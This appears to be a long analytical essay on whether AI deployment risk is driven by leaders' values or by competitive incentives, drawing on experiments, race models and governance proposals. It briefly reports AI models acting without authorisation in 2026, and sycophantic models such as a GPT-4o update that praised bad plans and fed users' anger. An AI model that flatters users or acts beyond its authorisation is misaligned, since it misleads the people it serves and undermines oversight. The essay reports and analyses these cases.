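Nearly all of this was persuasion about beliefs or attention, and much of it succeeded at that. Leaders who would once have dismissed the danger now describe it in public, fund safety research and publish tests. But it didn't get any of them to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training only after models acted without authorisation in 2026. Supporters of value change can fairly reply that hardly anyone has tried their method on these leaders, but that also means they have no example of it working.

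### Does moral argument change what people do?

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, had reason to doubt that studying ethics changes behavior. In his earlier research, ethics professors behaved no better than other professors, and they ate meat about as often, although they were more likely to call it wrong. He then tested the question on students with two colleagues who expected to find an effect. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided the discussion groups in four large philosophy courses between two topics, and their analysis included 1,143 students. Half the groups read a short article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The other half did the same with an article on giving to charity.

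About a week later, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals was unethical, compared with 29% of the others. In campus food receipts for 495 students, the share of purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. A second measure, based on $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, showed no difference, though only a third of the students used the vouchers. All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, so students may have responded to the teacher as much as to the argument.

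Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the exercise with teaching assistants of varied diets. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases, although they had receipts for only 113 of the students they taught. They had hoped to follow purchases for a year or more, but the pandemic prevented this. The best evidence on how long the effect lasts comes from another trial they describe, in which Andrew Jalil and colleagues studied 215 economics students and taught some of them about the climate and health effects of meat. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of the taught group's purchases, then gradually returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

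The charity half of the 2020 experiment may be more relevant to AI companies, because a chief executive whom an outsider asks to give up billions in sales is more like a student asked to give up luxuries than one choosing lunch. Students who had read that they ought to give up luxuries for the poor were *less* inclined to do so than students who had read about meat. On a scale from −3 to 3, their agreement that they planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries averaged −0.33, compared with 0.04 for the meat group. The students who read about charity may have resented the demand, or simply understood better how much they would be giving up.

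Experiments on charitable giving have had mixed results. Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May ran four online experiments in which people read a philosophical argument for charity, a story about a child whom donations had helped, or a neutral text. They then decided how much of a possible $10 prize to donate. The story raised donations by about a dollar, and the argument alone made no significant difference. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then held a contest for a better argument. The winning entry, by Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, raised the average donation from $2.58 to $3.98. So argument can move people to give, but most arguments probably don't, even though the people who wrote them presumably found them convincing.

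### Getting people to think about later generations

Another approach is to appeal to people's existing desire to be remembered well. In an online experiment with about 300 Americans, published in 2015, Lisa Zaval and colleagues had some participants first write a short essay on how they would like to be remembered. Those participants gave roughly a dollar more of a possible $10 bonus to an environmental charity than the others did. Founders of AI companies presumably think about their place in history more than most people do, so advocates could appeal to the same desire in them. But it could also lead founders to hurry, because the person who builds the first superintelligence will be remembered too.

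A much larger trial, reported by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues in 2024, gives reason for caution. It tested eleven ways of encouraging action on climate change with more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policy the most, by 2.6%. None of the eleven got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several made them do less.

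The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo has had larger effects by giving people a role. In his method, Future Design, some participants speak for people who don't yet exist. Saijo and colleagues had groups of three students choose between 3,600 yen, which cut what the next group could earn by 900 yen, and 2,700 yen, which left the next group no worse off. Only 28% of ordinary groups chose the smaller sum, compared with 60% of groups in which one member had the job of representing later generations. In the town of Yahaba, small groups of residents drew up plans for 2060. Those who imagined themselves living in that year proposed more demanding measures than those who spoke for the present. The method has the advantage of not depending on a lasting change in anyone's values, so a board could assign the role to one of its directors.

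In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Almost everyone ranks these in the same order, but people disagree about which step down is worse. Someone with strong long-term concern would usually pick the step from 80% to everyone, since it also removes all later generations. In the basic version of the question, only about 23% of Americans did. The figure rose to about 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to about 77% when they added that humanity would otherwise go on to a very good future.

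Participants in that study expressed more concern for future people because the researchers had drawn their attention to the future or told them something hopeful about it. The researchers didn't have to argue that they should care. Much of what looks like indifference to later generations may therefore be inattention, or doubt that the future will be worth having, and both should be easier to change than values. But the participants didn't have to give anything up to answer this way, and the study doesn't show whether they would have given the same answer a month later.

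### Judges and officials

Two studies have followed people with real authority. In *Altruism in Governance*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) studied all 213 people who entered Pakistan's elite civil service in one year as junior deputy ministers. In an earlier survey, 70% of such recruits had said they joined for the perks and power. The researchers randomly assigned the recruits to one of four short recorded lectures. The first said that empathy would help their careers, the second said that empathy can grow with practice, and the third combined these messages. The fourth was on macroeconomics.

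The career lecture raised altruism, measured in games with money, by at least 0.4 standard deviations, a sizeable effect for so little teaching. Two months later, recruits who had heard it were twice as likely to agree to give blood, but only if the blood bank asked for their exact blood type. Months after the lecture, they also chose more often to visit an orphanage or teach in a poor school instead of attending a talk by a senior official. The other two empathy lectures had no significant effect. Each group had only about 53 people, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen's *Training Effective Altruism*, an earlier draft, reported effects on policymaking a year later, but the 2024 paper's main findings don't include them.

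The theory that Mehmood and colleagues use to explain the result makes it an awkward precedent for value change. In slightly simplified notation, an official does an amount of good

*a* = (*v* + *wy*)/*k* + *μρ*

where *v* is how much she cares about doing good for its own sake, *y* is the outside reward for it, *w* is how much she wants that reward, and *k* is how quickly the effort becomes costly. The last term is her concern to appear good (*μ*) multiplied by how much her actions reveal about her motives (*ρ*). The successful lecture raised *y* by telling recruits that empathy pays, and left *v* alone. They became more generous because they saw more in it for themselves. The model also implies that *ρ* falls as rewards rise, since a good deed that pays well is weaker evidence of good motives.

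The other study, *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024), looked at people at the height of their careers. Between 1976 and 1999, almost half of US federal judges attended a two-week economics course funded largely by business and conservative foundations. The study compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues on the same court in the same year. Places went to whoever applied first, and the course was usually full, so when a judge attended was partly luck. After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, voted against regulators more often, especially in labour and environmental cases, and were more likely to send offenders to prison.

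This is the strongest evidence that ideas can change how powerful people use their power. The course changed both beliefs and values, because it taught judges what effects legal rules have and that they should evaluate rules by their efficiency. Teaching officials about evidence without teaching them values can also have an effect. Ash and colleagues cite an experiment in which Brazilian mayors changed their policies after learning the results of research. VoxDev's *Training policymakers in econometrics* describes Pakistani deputy ministers who became more responsive to causal evidence after econometrics training.

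But a federal judge is about as free to act on a new idea as anyone in public life. She has life tenure and no competitors, and she doesn't need investors' approval to rule differently. A chief executive whose views changed after a similar course would still face a board, a cloud partner and pressure to keep up with rivals' releases. Judges also volunteered for the course and enjoyed it, whereas an executive may be much warier of people who want her to slow down.

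A further difficulty is that even an average effect that would please a teacher is of limited use to someone who needs a particular person to change. The fall in meat purchases in the first Riverside experiment, from about 52% to 45%, would result if one meat-eater in eight gave up meat and the rest changed nothing. If moral argument worked equally well on chief executives, which is a generous assumption, someone who approached the heads of five companies would have about an even chance of converting at least one, and about one chance in 33,000 of converting all five. Executives can spend years discussing AI risk instead of 50 minutes, and they influence one another, but the difficulty would remain.

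### Should anyone try to spread their values?

In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was sceptical of attempts to change society's long-term values so that future people would use their resources differently. He thought it far-fetched that this could work, but his main objection was that success would not be particularly desirable.

He was answering an essay by Brian Tomasik on the website Reducing Suffering. Tomasik imagines someone who wants the future to contain a lot of something few other people value. The expected amount is the chance *P* that humanity survives and spreads into space, multiplied by the share *s* of influential people who want the same thing. Raising either factor by 1% does the same amount of good, so this person should work on whichever is easier to raise in percentage terms. Tomasik guesses that an organisation with several million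 dollars would be lucky to cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, but might increase the number of people who support a rare value by between 1% and 10%.

By Tomasik's formula, spreading values is better than working on survival only when the values are rare and futures shaped by others are nearly worthless. If 1% of influential people share a value, and an ordinary future is half as good as the ideal one, a 1% improvement in survival is worth about as much as a 50% increase in supporters. Most people who worry about AI would be glad of an ordinary human future, so on this argument they have little reason to promote unusual ideals when they could work on survival.

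The most influential objection is that spreading values is often zero-sum. If one group campaigns for its values, others campaign for theirs, and all spend money they could have put into something they agree on. Tomasik at first resisted this objection but later accepted much of it. He added a note to his essay saying that the essay encouraged people to defect where they should cooperate. He made an exception for helping people discover what they really care about through arguments and thought experiments, which he thinks everyone should welcome.

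Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, published by a research group that works on reducing future suffering, defends more of the practice. Baumann points out that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, so most people lose little if others become more altruistic, especially if the alternative is selfishness. Advocates also don't have to convert a majority. Societies that care little about farm animals still require slaughterhouses to stun them, and modest concern might similarly prevent a large part of future harm. New values wouldn't need to last for centuries either, if the people who adopt them help to shape AI in the next few decades. Baumann suggests combining the two approaches by "shaping the values of the people who shape technology", which is nearly the strategy discussed here.

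Christiano's objection is weaker against that strategy than against the campaigns he had in mind. Hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, so an executive who gives more weight to later generations when deciding on a release isn't taking anything from people with other ideals. The objection is stronger if concern for the long term comes with disputed views, for example about whether creating more people is good in itself or whether digital minds should inherit the world, as Page reportedly thought they should.

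Later events have also weakened one of Baumann's replies. In 2017, Baumann was reassured that there was no movement against effective altruism. By 2023, "effective accelerationists" were campaigning for faster AI development, and the investor Marc Andreessen had published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which he described talk of existential risk as part of a long campaign against technology. The executives whom safety advocates hoped to persuade were hearing from both sides, much as one would expect if the zero-sum argument is right.

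### Advice from AI

A chief executive may consult an AI model many times a day, even if she has no time to study philosophy, and MacAskill sees this as an opportunity. In Forethought's essay on improving the future, he argues that AI advisers could either serve their users' narrow self-interest or push back where a virtuous person would, gently guiding them towards better aims. He compares this to the difference between a president whose advisers have moral character and one who has "cronies and yes-men".

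Robert Wiblin told MacAskill in an interview recorded in February 2026 that many people find the idea of AI trying to improve them creepy, and might refuse to use a model that weighed their requests against its plans for doing so. MacAskill answered that the ideal adviser lies somewhere between a hammer, which does whatever its owner wants, and an AI that pursues its own goals. He wants AI to have broad, uncontroversial social concerns, help users reflect, and point out consequences for other people that users may have overlooked, without promoting a particular moral view.

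There is some reason to expect advisers to influence the people they advise. Ash and colleagues cite research showing that US Supreme Court justices sometimes vote differently when the ideology of their clerks changes. AI models can also change stubborn beliefs. In a 2024 study of more than 2,000 Americans, Thomas Costello and colleagues found that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced participants' belief in a conspiracy theory they had endorsed by about 20% on average, for at least two months. It is much less clear whether models can change values as durably as beliefs.

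Flattery is the more immediate danger. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model far too agreeable. The model praised bad plans and encouraged users' doubts and anger. The company blamed its training for relying too heavily on users' immediate reactions. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again.

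That preference gives companies a commercial reason to build the yes-men. MacAskill doubts that companies will build the most reflective kind of adviser anyway, because they want predictable models that avoid controversy. The problem is worse for the heads of AI companies. As Wiblin observed, a few people inside each company control a model's character, so an executive who tires of an adviser that questions her release dates can have it retrained. MacAskill suggests that an independent agency rate models on how much they improve their users' beliefs and decisions. It could warn customers about a flattering model, but it would also need to test the versions that executives use inside their companies, which outsiders rarely see.

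## The case that incentives decide, whoever is in charge

Even an honest AI adviser would have to tell the chief executive in the earlier example that the company will lose customers if it delays for six months, and that she may lose her job. People who think incentives matter more than values start from facts like these. They argue that almost anyone running the company would face the same pressures and give way to them, so replacing her or changing what she cares about achieves little. They think reformers should instead change what people gain by deploying and lose by waiting.

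### Why people with ordinary values might deploy a dangerous system

Katja Grace explains in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) why people might deploy an AI system that they knew might end humanity, even though almost nobody wants that to happen. Someone who takes such a risk keeps the benefit, while most of the possible loss falls on other people. The harm may also be decades away, or may never happen. Many people say they don't value humanity's long-term survival for its own sake, and people commonly give much less weight to future strangers than to themselves.

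In Grace's main example, a project leader must either deploy the largest model so far or try to call off the project. The leader believes that models become a threat to humanity's existence at some size, but she doesn't know which, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. She values the future of humanity a lot, though not ten times as much as her career, which would suffer badly if she called off the project.

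Suppose that calling off the deployment would end her career. Stopping removes a 1% chance of losing humanity's future, so it is worthwhile to her only if she values that future at more than 100 careers. If she values it at ten, stopping would mean giving up a whole career to save the equivalent of a tenth of one, so she deploys. She can make this choice without being callous or misjudging the danger. But if fifty project leaders make the same choice about fifty models, each with an independent 1% chance of being dangerous, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them deploys a dangerous model.

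Customers can reason the same way. Grace describes someone who can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. He thinks that AI systems like this are gradually taking control away from humanity, and he minds, but his own purchase adds very little to the problem and a human lawyer would cost him $9,900 more. Nobody selects a company's customers for their values, as a company can when it chooses a chief executive.

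The project leader has even less reason to refuse if she expects another company to deploy a similar model anyway. She would make the same sacrifice but prevent less harm, so she would have to value the future even more highly to refuse. Even if every leader in the industry preferred that nobody deploy such a model, each could still decide to deploy it.

Values do affect the decision in Grace's example, since a leader who valued the future at 200 careers would stop. But a leader who valued it at only ten would also stop if she had to give up less than a tenth of a career to do so. Supporters of the incentives view think it is easier to reduce what leaders give up by stopping than to find leaders who care twenty times as much about the future, or to persuade leaders to care that much.

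### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of competition between AI developers. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

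Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by at most one point. That rarely changes the winner when *μ* is large, because the teams differ so much in skill, but it often does when *μ* is small.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

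Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it might have won anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain and the cost are equal:

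*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ* is at least *en*, the teams take every precaution. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams are completely safe, but five teams choose *s* = 0.4 and run a 60% risk of disaster. Each added team makes the others less likely to win, so they have less reason to worry about the danger in their own systems, but they still gain as much by cutting precautions.

Information usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. When every team knows every other's capability, the strongest always wins, but it takes full precautions only if its lead over the runner-up is at least *e*. If the lead is smaller, its safety level is the lead divided by *e*, so the closest races are the most dangerous. The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with *μ* = 2.

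| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams generally mean more danger, but extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Under those conditions, only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

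Values have a large effect in this model through enmity (*e*), although the model is often used to argue that competition reduces safety whoever is competing. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to a rival compared with how much it minds a disaster. Suppose a team values its own success at 100, a rival's at 50 and a disaster at 0, so that *e* is 0.5. If the team also cared about later generations and so valued a disaster at −400, *e* would fall to 50/500, or 0.1. With five such teams that know only their own capabilities, the risk of disaster falls from 44% to about 3%.

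The calculation assumes that all five teams change their values together. If only one team took more care, it would lose to the others more often. Good intentions can also raise enmity, as in Zarkesh's account of Anthropic. A team that cares about the future still has a high *e* if it expects a rival's success to be terrible for the world.

### Rivals who watch each other

The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety levels once, but real companies can see what their rivals do and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

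When that risk is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, because a firm does better by pausing until safety research catches up, even if it cares only about profit. In between, either racing or pausing can be stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a related argument that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

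Here, openness makes pausing easier to sustain, the opposite of its effect in the one-off race. If a firm can hide its internal progress for a time, it can build up a lead before its rival responds. With openness, the firms can react to what they learn, whereas in the one-off race a team can only use the information to judge whether cutting precautions is likely to be worthwhile.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate two incentives to hurry. One is the dangerous valley, in which each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The other is the contest for commercial leadership. In Gan's main scenario, three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed one rule, chosen to suit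 their joint interests, for what share of their computing power to devote to more capable AI, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe.

Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap between those two probabilities. Removing it second closes less, and the average over both orders is 65%. These figures are limited evidence because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The model shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but it can't show that the contest is that strong.

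There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put each of 338 people in a simple race against one opponent. In each round, players chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

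The researchers expected players to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices, but the data supported neither expectation. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. This fits the incentives view, although the researchers only looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later, so individual differences didn't disappear. A player's recklessness endangered only that player, so the experiment measured people's attitudes to their own risks, not the concern for others that selection is meant to find.

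### What would remain without competition

Paul Christiano, whose distinction between paying the alignment tax and reducing it shaped much of this debate, told 80,000 Hours while he worked at OpenAI that competitive pressure is in some sense the only reason there is a problem. He meant competition for wealth as well as an arms race between states. Much of the world's wealth, including everything in space, has no owner yet, and whoever develops technology faster will claim more of it. If everyone's share were secure, a cautious group could take its time and ignore the others.

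But he added that the problem would remain even if nobody had to hurry, perhaps "a third as large". Most people care a lot about having nicer things next year, so many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical to get rich or speed up other technology.

The estimate is a guess, but if it is roughly right, competition alone can't explain early deployment. A company with no rivals would still have an owner who wanted the profits, customers who wanted the product and perhaps an ailing founder who hoped for new medicine. An agreement between companies wouldn't remove any of those reasons to deploy early. In Gan's model, coordinated companies run a risk of only about 4%, partly because the model leaves out customers' wish for better services.

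The remaining third could be an incentive problem too, since an owner who wants profits sooner is responding to an incentive. But how strongly people respond depends on how much weight they give to next year compared with the next century, and concern for the long term would change that weighting. Christiano was very uncertain about how much the people in charge would go out of their way to avoid a catastrophe. He thought people's behaviour accounted for more of the uncertainty about the outcome than advance technical research did, but that changing it by even a tenth would be an "epic project".

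### Do leaders make a difference?

If incentives largely determine what organisations do, replacing the person at the top should make little difference. Economists have tested this prediction in companies and countries.

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed about 500 top managers who had worked for at least two large American firms, usually for several years at each. To study dividends, for example, they first measured how much of the variation in payouts they could explain by the firm, its finances and the year. They then added the identity of its managers. If the same person paid unusually high dividends at both firms, this would explain more of the variation.

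Accounting for individual managers raised the share of variation explained from 65% to 72% for dividends, from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions and from 78% to 83% for spending on research and development. Bertrand and Schoar cautioned that they weren't measuring what managers caused, because firms don't hire managers at random. A board that has already decided to expand may look for someone with a record of buying companies.

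Later research made the result look much weaker. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) found that when chief executives left for reasons unrelated to the firm's situation, the firm's policies changed no more than usual afterwards. Policies changed much more after other departures, especially when the board probably had many candidates to choose from. *Revisiting managerial "style"* (Jarosiewicz and Ross, 2023) repeated the original study and mostly found smaller effects. It then randomly reassigned managers to firms where they had never worked, and these imaginary careers explained the firms' policies about as well as the real ones did. Much of the apparent effect may therefore come from the statistical method.

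Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, designed a test to avoid this problem. They repeatedly shuffled the order in which a firm's leaders had served, keeping each leader's length of service the same. If leaders matter, the real order should fit the firm's history better than the shuffled ones. For chief executives of nearly 600 large American companies, the real order's advantage was statistically significant on only one of nine measures, cash holdings. Nine independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance more than a third of the time.

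National leaders seem to matter more. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) compares economic growth in the five years before and after 57 leaders died in office from illness or accident. It excludes assassinations because they may have political or economic causes. Growth changed more after these deaths than it usually did in the same countries. The paper estimates that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in an air crash in 1986.

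The effect was about 2.1 points in autocracies, and larger in those without a legislature or political parties. Jones and Olken found no effect in democracies, though only 22 of the leaders who died had governed one. Berry and Fowler's shuffling test also gave about 1.5 points for all countries and no clear effect in established democracies. William Easterly and Steven Pennings, however, found in *Leader Value Added* that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth, and that autocrats were no more likely to have one than democratic leaders.

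Most plausibly, leaders matter where they are largely free to act on their own judgement. An ordinary chief executive is constrained by a board, investors and competitors. A founder with most of a company's votes resembles an autocrat inside the company, although competitors still limit what that founder can do. Dessein and Santos argue in *Managerial Style and Attention* that small differences in managers' expertise can lead to very different conduct in complex environments, because managers direct their limited attention in ways that amplify those differences. If they are right, whether an AI company's chief executive understands safety research could matter a good deal.

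None of these studies measured anything close to a deployment decision. A company's debt and a country's growth reflect thousands of choices, whereas one person can cancel a release in an afternoon. Jones and Olken also looked for changes in wars, which are more like a deployment decision, and found none, but wars were too rare in their data for them to be confident.

The studies also compare only the leaders whom organisations choose. Berry and Fowler point out that their result could mean either that chief executives don't matter or that firms select and reward them so effectively that most perform alike. If every board looks for commercial drive, comparing the people they appoint won't show what someone with strong concern for the long-term future would have done. Fee and colleagues found that policy changes more when a board has a wide choice of replacements, which suggests that appointments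 can matter a good deal when the board wants a change. Anyone who hopes to influence AI deployment through the choice of leaders may therefore have to start with the board.

### Changing the incentives

Supporters of the incentives view mainly want to reduce the alignment tax, make developers pay for the harm they cause, and bind all of them to the same rules.

When the alignment tax is lower, teams gain less by cutting precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards kinds of AI in which risk-taking brings little advantage. In their model, this raises *μ*. With five teams, *e* = 1 and no information, raising *μ* from 2 to 4 reduces the risk of disaster from 60% to 20% without any change in the teams' values.

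*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability among the things that can prevent the dangerous valley, where competition makes everyone less safe. The company in the earlier example, with $10 billion to gain, would accept a risk of up to 20%, while society's limit is 1%. If a court could make the company pay society's full loss of $2 trillion, it would accept at most 0.5%. But a company can't pay more than it has. If this one is worth $500 billion, it would accept up to 2%, twice society's limit. And after an extinction there would be no courts to sue in, so liability deters the worst outcome only if smaller accidents make companies careful first.

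Insurance could help with the first of these problems. An anonymous expert in the survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. One developer's accident would then cost all the others money, so they would have a reason to check on each other and set minimum standards.

Binding agreements address the competition between companies directly. In Gan's model, when one company restrains itself, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry's risk falls much less than it would if the same rule bound everyone. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, with no limit on speed, only reduces the modeled chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. By the same reasoning, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies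 signed in September 2026, not to slow the race. It provides for safety audits but lets each company develop as fast as it likes.

But somebody has to write these rules, sign them and enforce them. A legislator must be willing to offend a powerful industry, and a chief executive must agree to inspections that could expose her own company. Fudenberg and Koh note that pausing would be easier to sustain if firms gave any weight to the losses of the rest of society. In the middle range of their model, where either racing or pausing can last, the outcome could also depend heavily on whether the two people in charge are inclined to trust each other.

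People who think incentives decide can answer that joining an agreement takes much less virtue than refusing alone. Grace's project leader values humanity's future at ten careers, so removing a 1% risk to it is worth a tenth of a career to her. She won't give up her whole career for that, but she might well vote for a rule that slowed every company equally. She would keep her job and her company would keep its place in the race, so she might lose the equivalent of a twentieth of a career. Dario Amodei called publicly for slower development in September 2026, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, but a chief executive can sincerely want such a rule and still race until it exists.

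Enforcement is harder, because a regulator who blocks a popular model may face angry customers, a hostile president and the end of her career, while nearly all the benefit goes to people who will never know she prevented anything. She has to make much the same calculation as the project leader.

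## The case against choosing decision-makers for their values

If regulators face the same temptations as project leaders, people who worry about AI have a reason to choose regulators for their values too. A network that did this in both companies and government would have picked many of the people who decide what to deploy, and hardly anyone outside the network would have agreed to it. Some people who share the network's fears think it shouldn't try, because they expect other groups to resist and doubt that anyone can reliably tell who deserves such power. They also think everyone should share in making a decision that puts all their lives at risk.

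### A bigger pie or a bigger slice

MacAskill raises the first two of these worries in the same essay that recommends empowering responsible actors. He distinguishes between enlarging the pie, which makes the future better by most people's standards, and getting a bigger slice of it for one's own values. He argues that going after a bigger slice is uncooperative, especially when people conclude that they themselves are the most responsible actors.

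Part of his argument is practical. People help with plans they like and obstruct plans that take something from them, so someone who tries to create gains for everyone will usually achieve more. People also have good reason to distrust anyone who seeks power to do good, since a selfish person would claim the same motive.

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024) applies this to people who work on AI safety. He calls their community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and preferring people who worry about AI when awarding jobs and grants, which is a form of selection. Outsiders can't check the motives, so they look at who is gaining power and push back. Ngo thinks hostile press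 coverage and the accelerationist movement are partly a result of this. He recommends informing the public and working to prevent concentrated power. He also thinks decision-makers' competence matters more than whether they worry about AI now, because more of them will start to worry as the evidence accumulates.

Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote this, and his advice would have suited a company that was seeking enormous power. He has since left, and in a later comment he said the most important lesson of the past decade was how AI companies had captured "AI safety". He wrote that the community can't reliably improve the world until it gets much better at dealing with adversaries. Anyone who followed both pieces of advice would have to want power less while getting better at fighting for it. Another reader, reviewing the original post, doubted that modesty would have helped. This reader argued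 that any issue that becomes prominent enough in the United States also becomes partisan, so safety advocates would have met a backlash anyway.

MacAskill's other argument for cooperation comes from decision theory. Suppose ten groups with different ideals have equal influence over a future worth 100. If each uses a fifth of its resources trying to gain on the others, their efforts cancel out, and each gets a tenth of 80. A person behind a "veil of ignorance", who didn't know which group she belonged to, would choose a truce because she would expect 10 from it and only 8 from the contest. MacAskill thinks people should often act as she would, even though they know which group is theirs.

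But she would want an exception if some candidates for power were more likely to destroy the whole pie. Suppose the person now in charge would accept a 20% chance of destroying it and a possible replacement would accept only 2%. The replacement raises the pie's expected value from 80 to 98, so the groups gain on average even if making the change uses up 5 in total. However, each group may sincerely believe its own candidate is the careful one. Then all ten use up 5 each on campaigning, half the pie is gone, and the group that campaigned best wins. So the argument from the veil has little force against choosing people for a kind of caution that rival groups can recognise, but much more against a network that relies on its own judgement of who is careful.

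MacAskill also draws on work with Fin Moorhouse about moral progress. They argue that the futures with the most at stake are those where people who reflect have a good chance of converging on the right moral view and acting on it. In those futures nobody needs to make their own values win, and it matters more that many moral views keep some power and can argue or compromise with one another. A leader who prevents extinction helps all of these views, but a rule that only longtermists may lead would shut most of them out.

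None of this is decisive, as MacAskill himself says. Abolitionists, suffragists and civil rights campaigners all spent decades building influence, and he adds that well-meaning people can be too trusting of bad actors. But these movements are only partly comparable to choosing decision-makers for their values. Suffragists sought power for millions of women, who could then vote however they liked, while a funder who places sympathetic staff in government gains influence mainly for people who share its views. Abolitionists weren't always open about their aims either. In 1806 the lawyer James Stephen helped pass a bill in the British Parliament that looked like a measure against France but banned a large part of the British slave trade, and few people now wish he had been more candid. However, this success didn't put Stephen in charge of anything, while whoever controls a superintelligence may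 have a great deal of power.

### Misjudging oneself and other people

MacAskill gives several reasons to doubt that people who gain power for good ends will use it as they expect. They may give in to temptation, lose their judgement once surrounded only by yes-men, or change their aims. They may also have misunderstood their motives from the start. Evolution could have favoured people who sincerely believed they would rule well, since sincerity helps to win support, but who served themselves once in power. Evidence on whether power changes people in these ways is mixed, but MacAskill argues that nobody can rule it out by examining their own conscience.

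Judging other people is no easier. In March 2022, when Elon Musk was thinking of buying Twitter, MacAskill suggested Sam Bankman-Fried as a partner. *What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, quotes the text messages, which a court later released. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied "Very much so!" and described him as "very dedicated to making the long-term future of humanity go well." FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from its customers.

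Professional investors with every reason to check FTX's accounts had also trusted Bankman-Fried, so the mistake wasn't unique to effective altruists. But MacAskill had known him for years, and recommended him to Musk by citing his concern for the long-term future, the same trait that people choosing decision-makers for their values would look for. That concern may even have been genuine, but Musk couldn't infer from it whether Bankman-Fried was honest.

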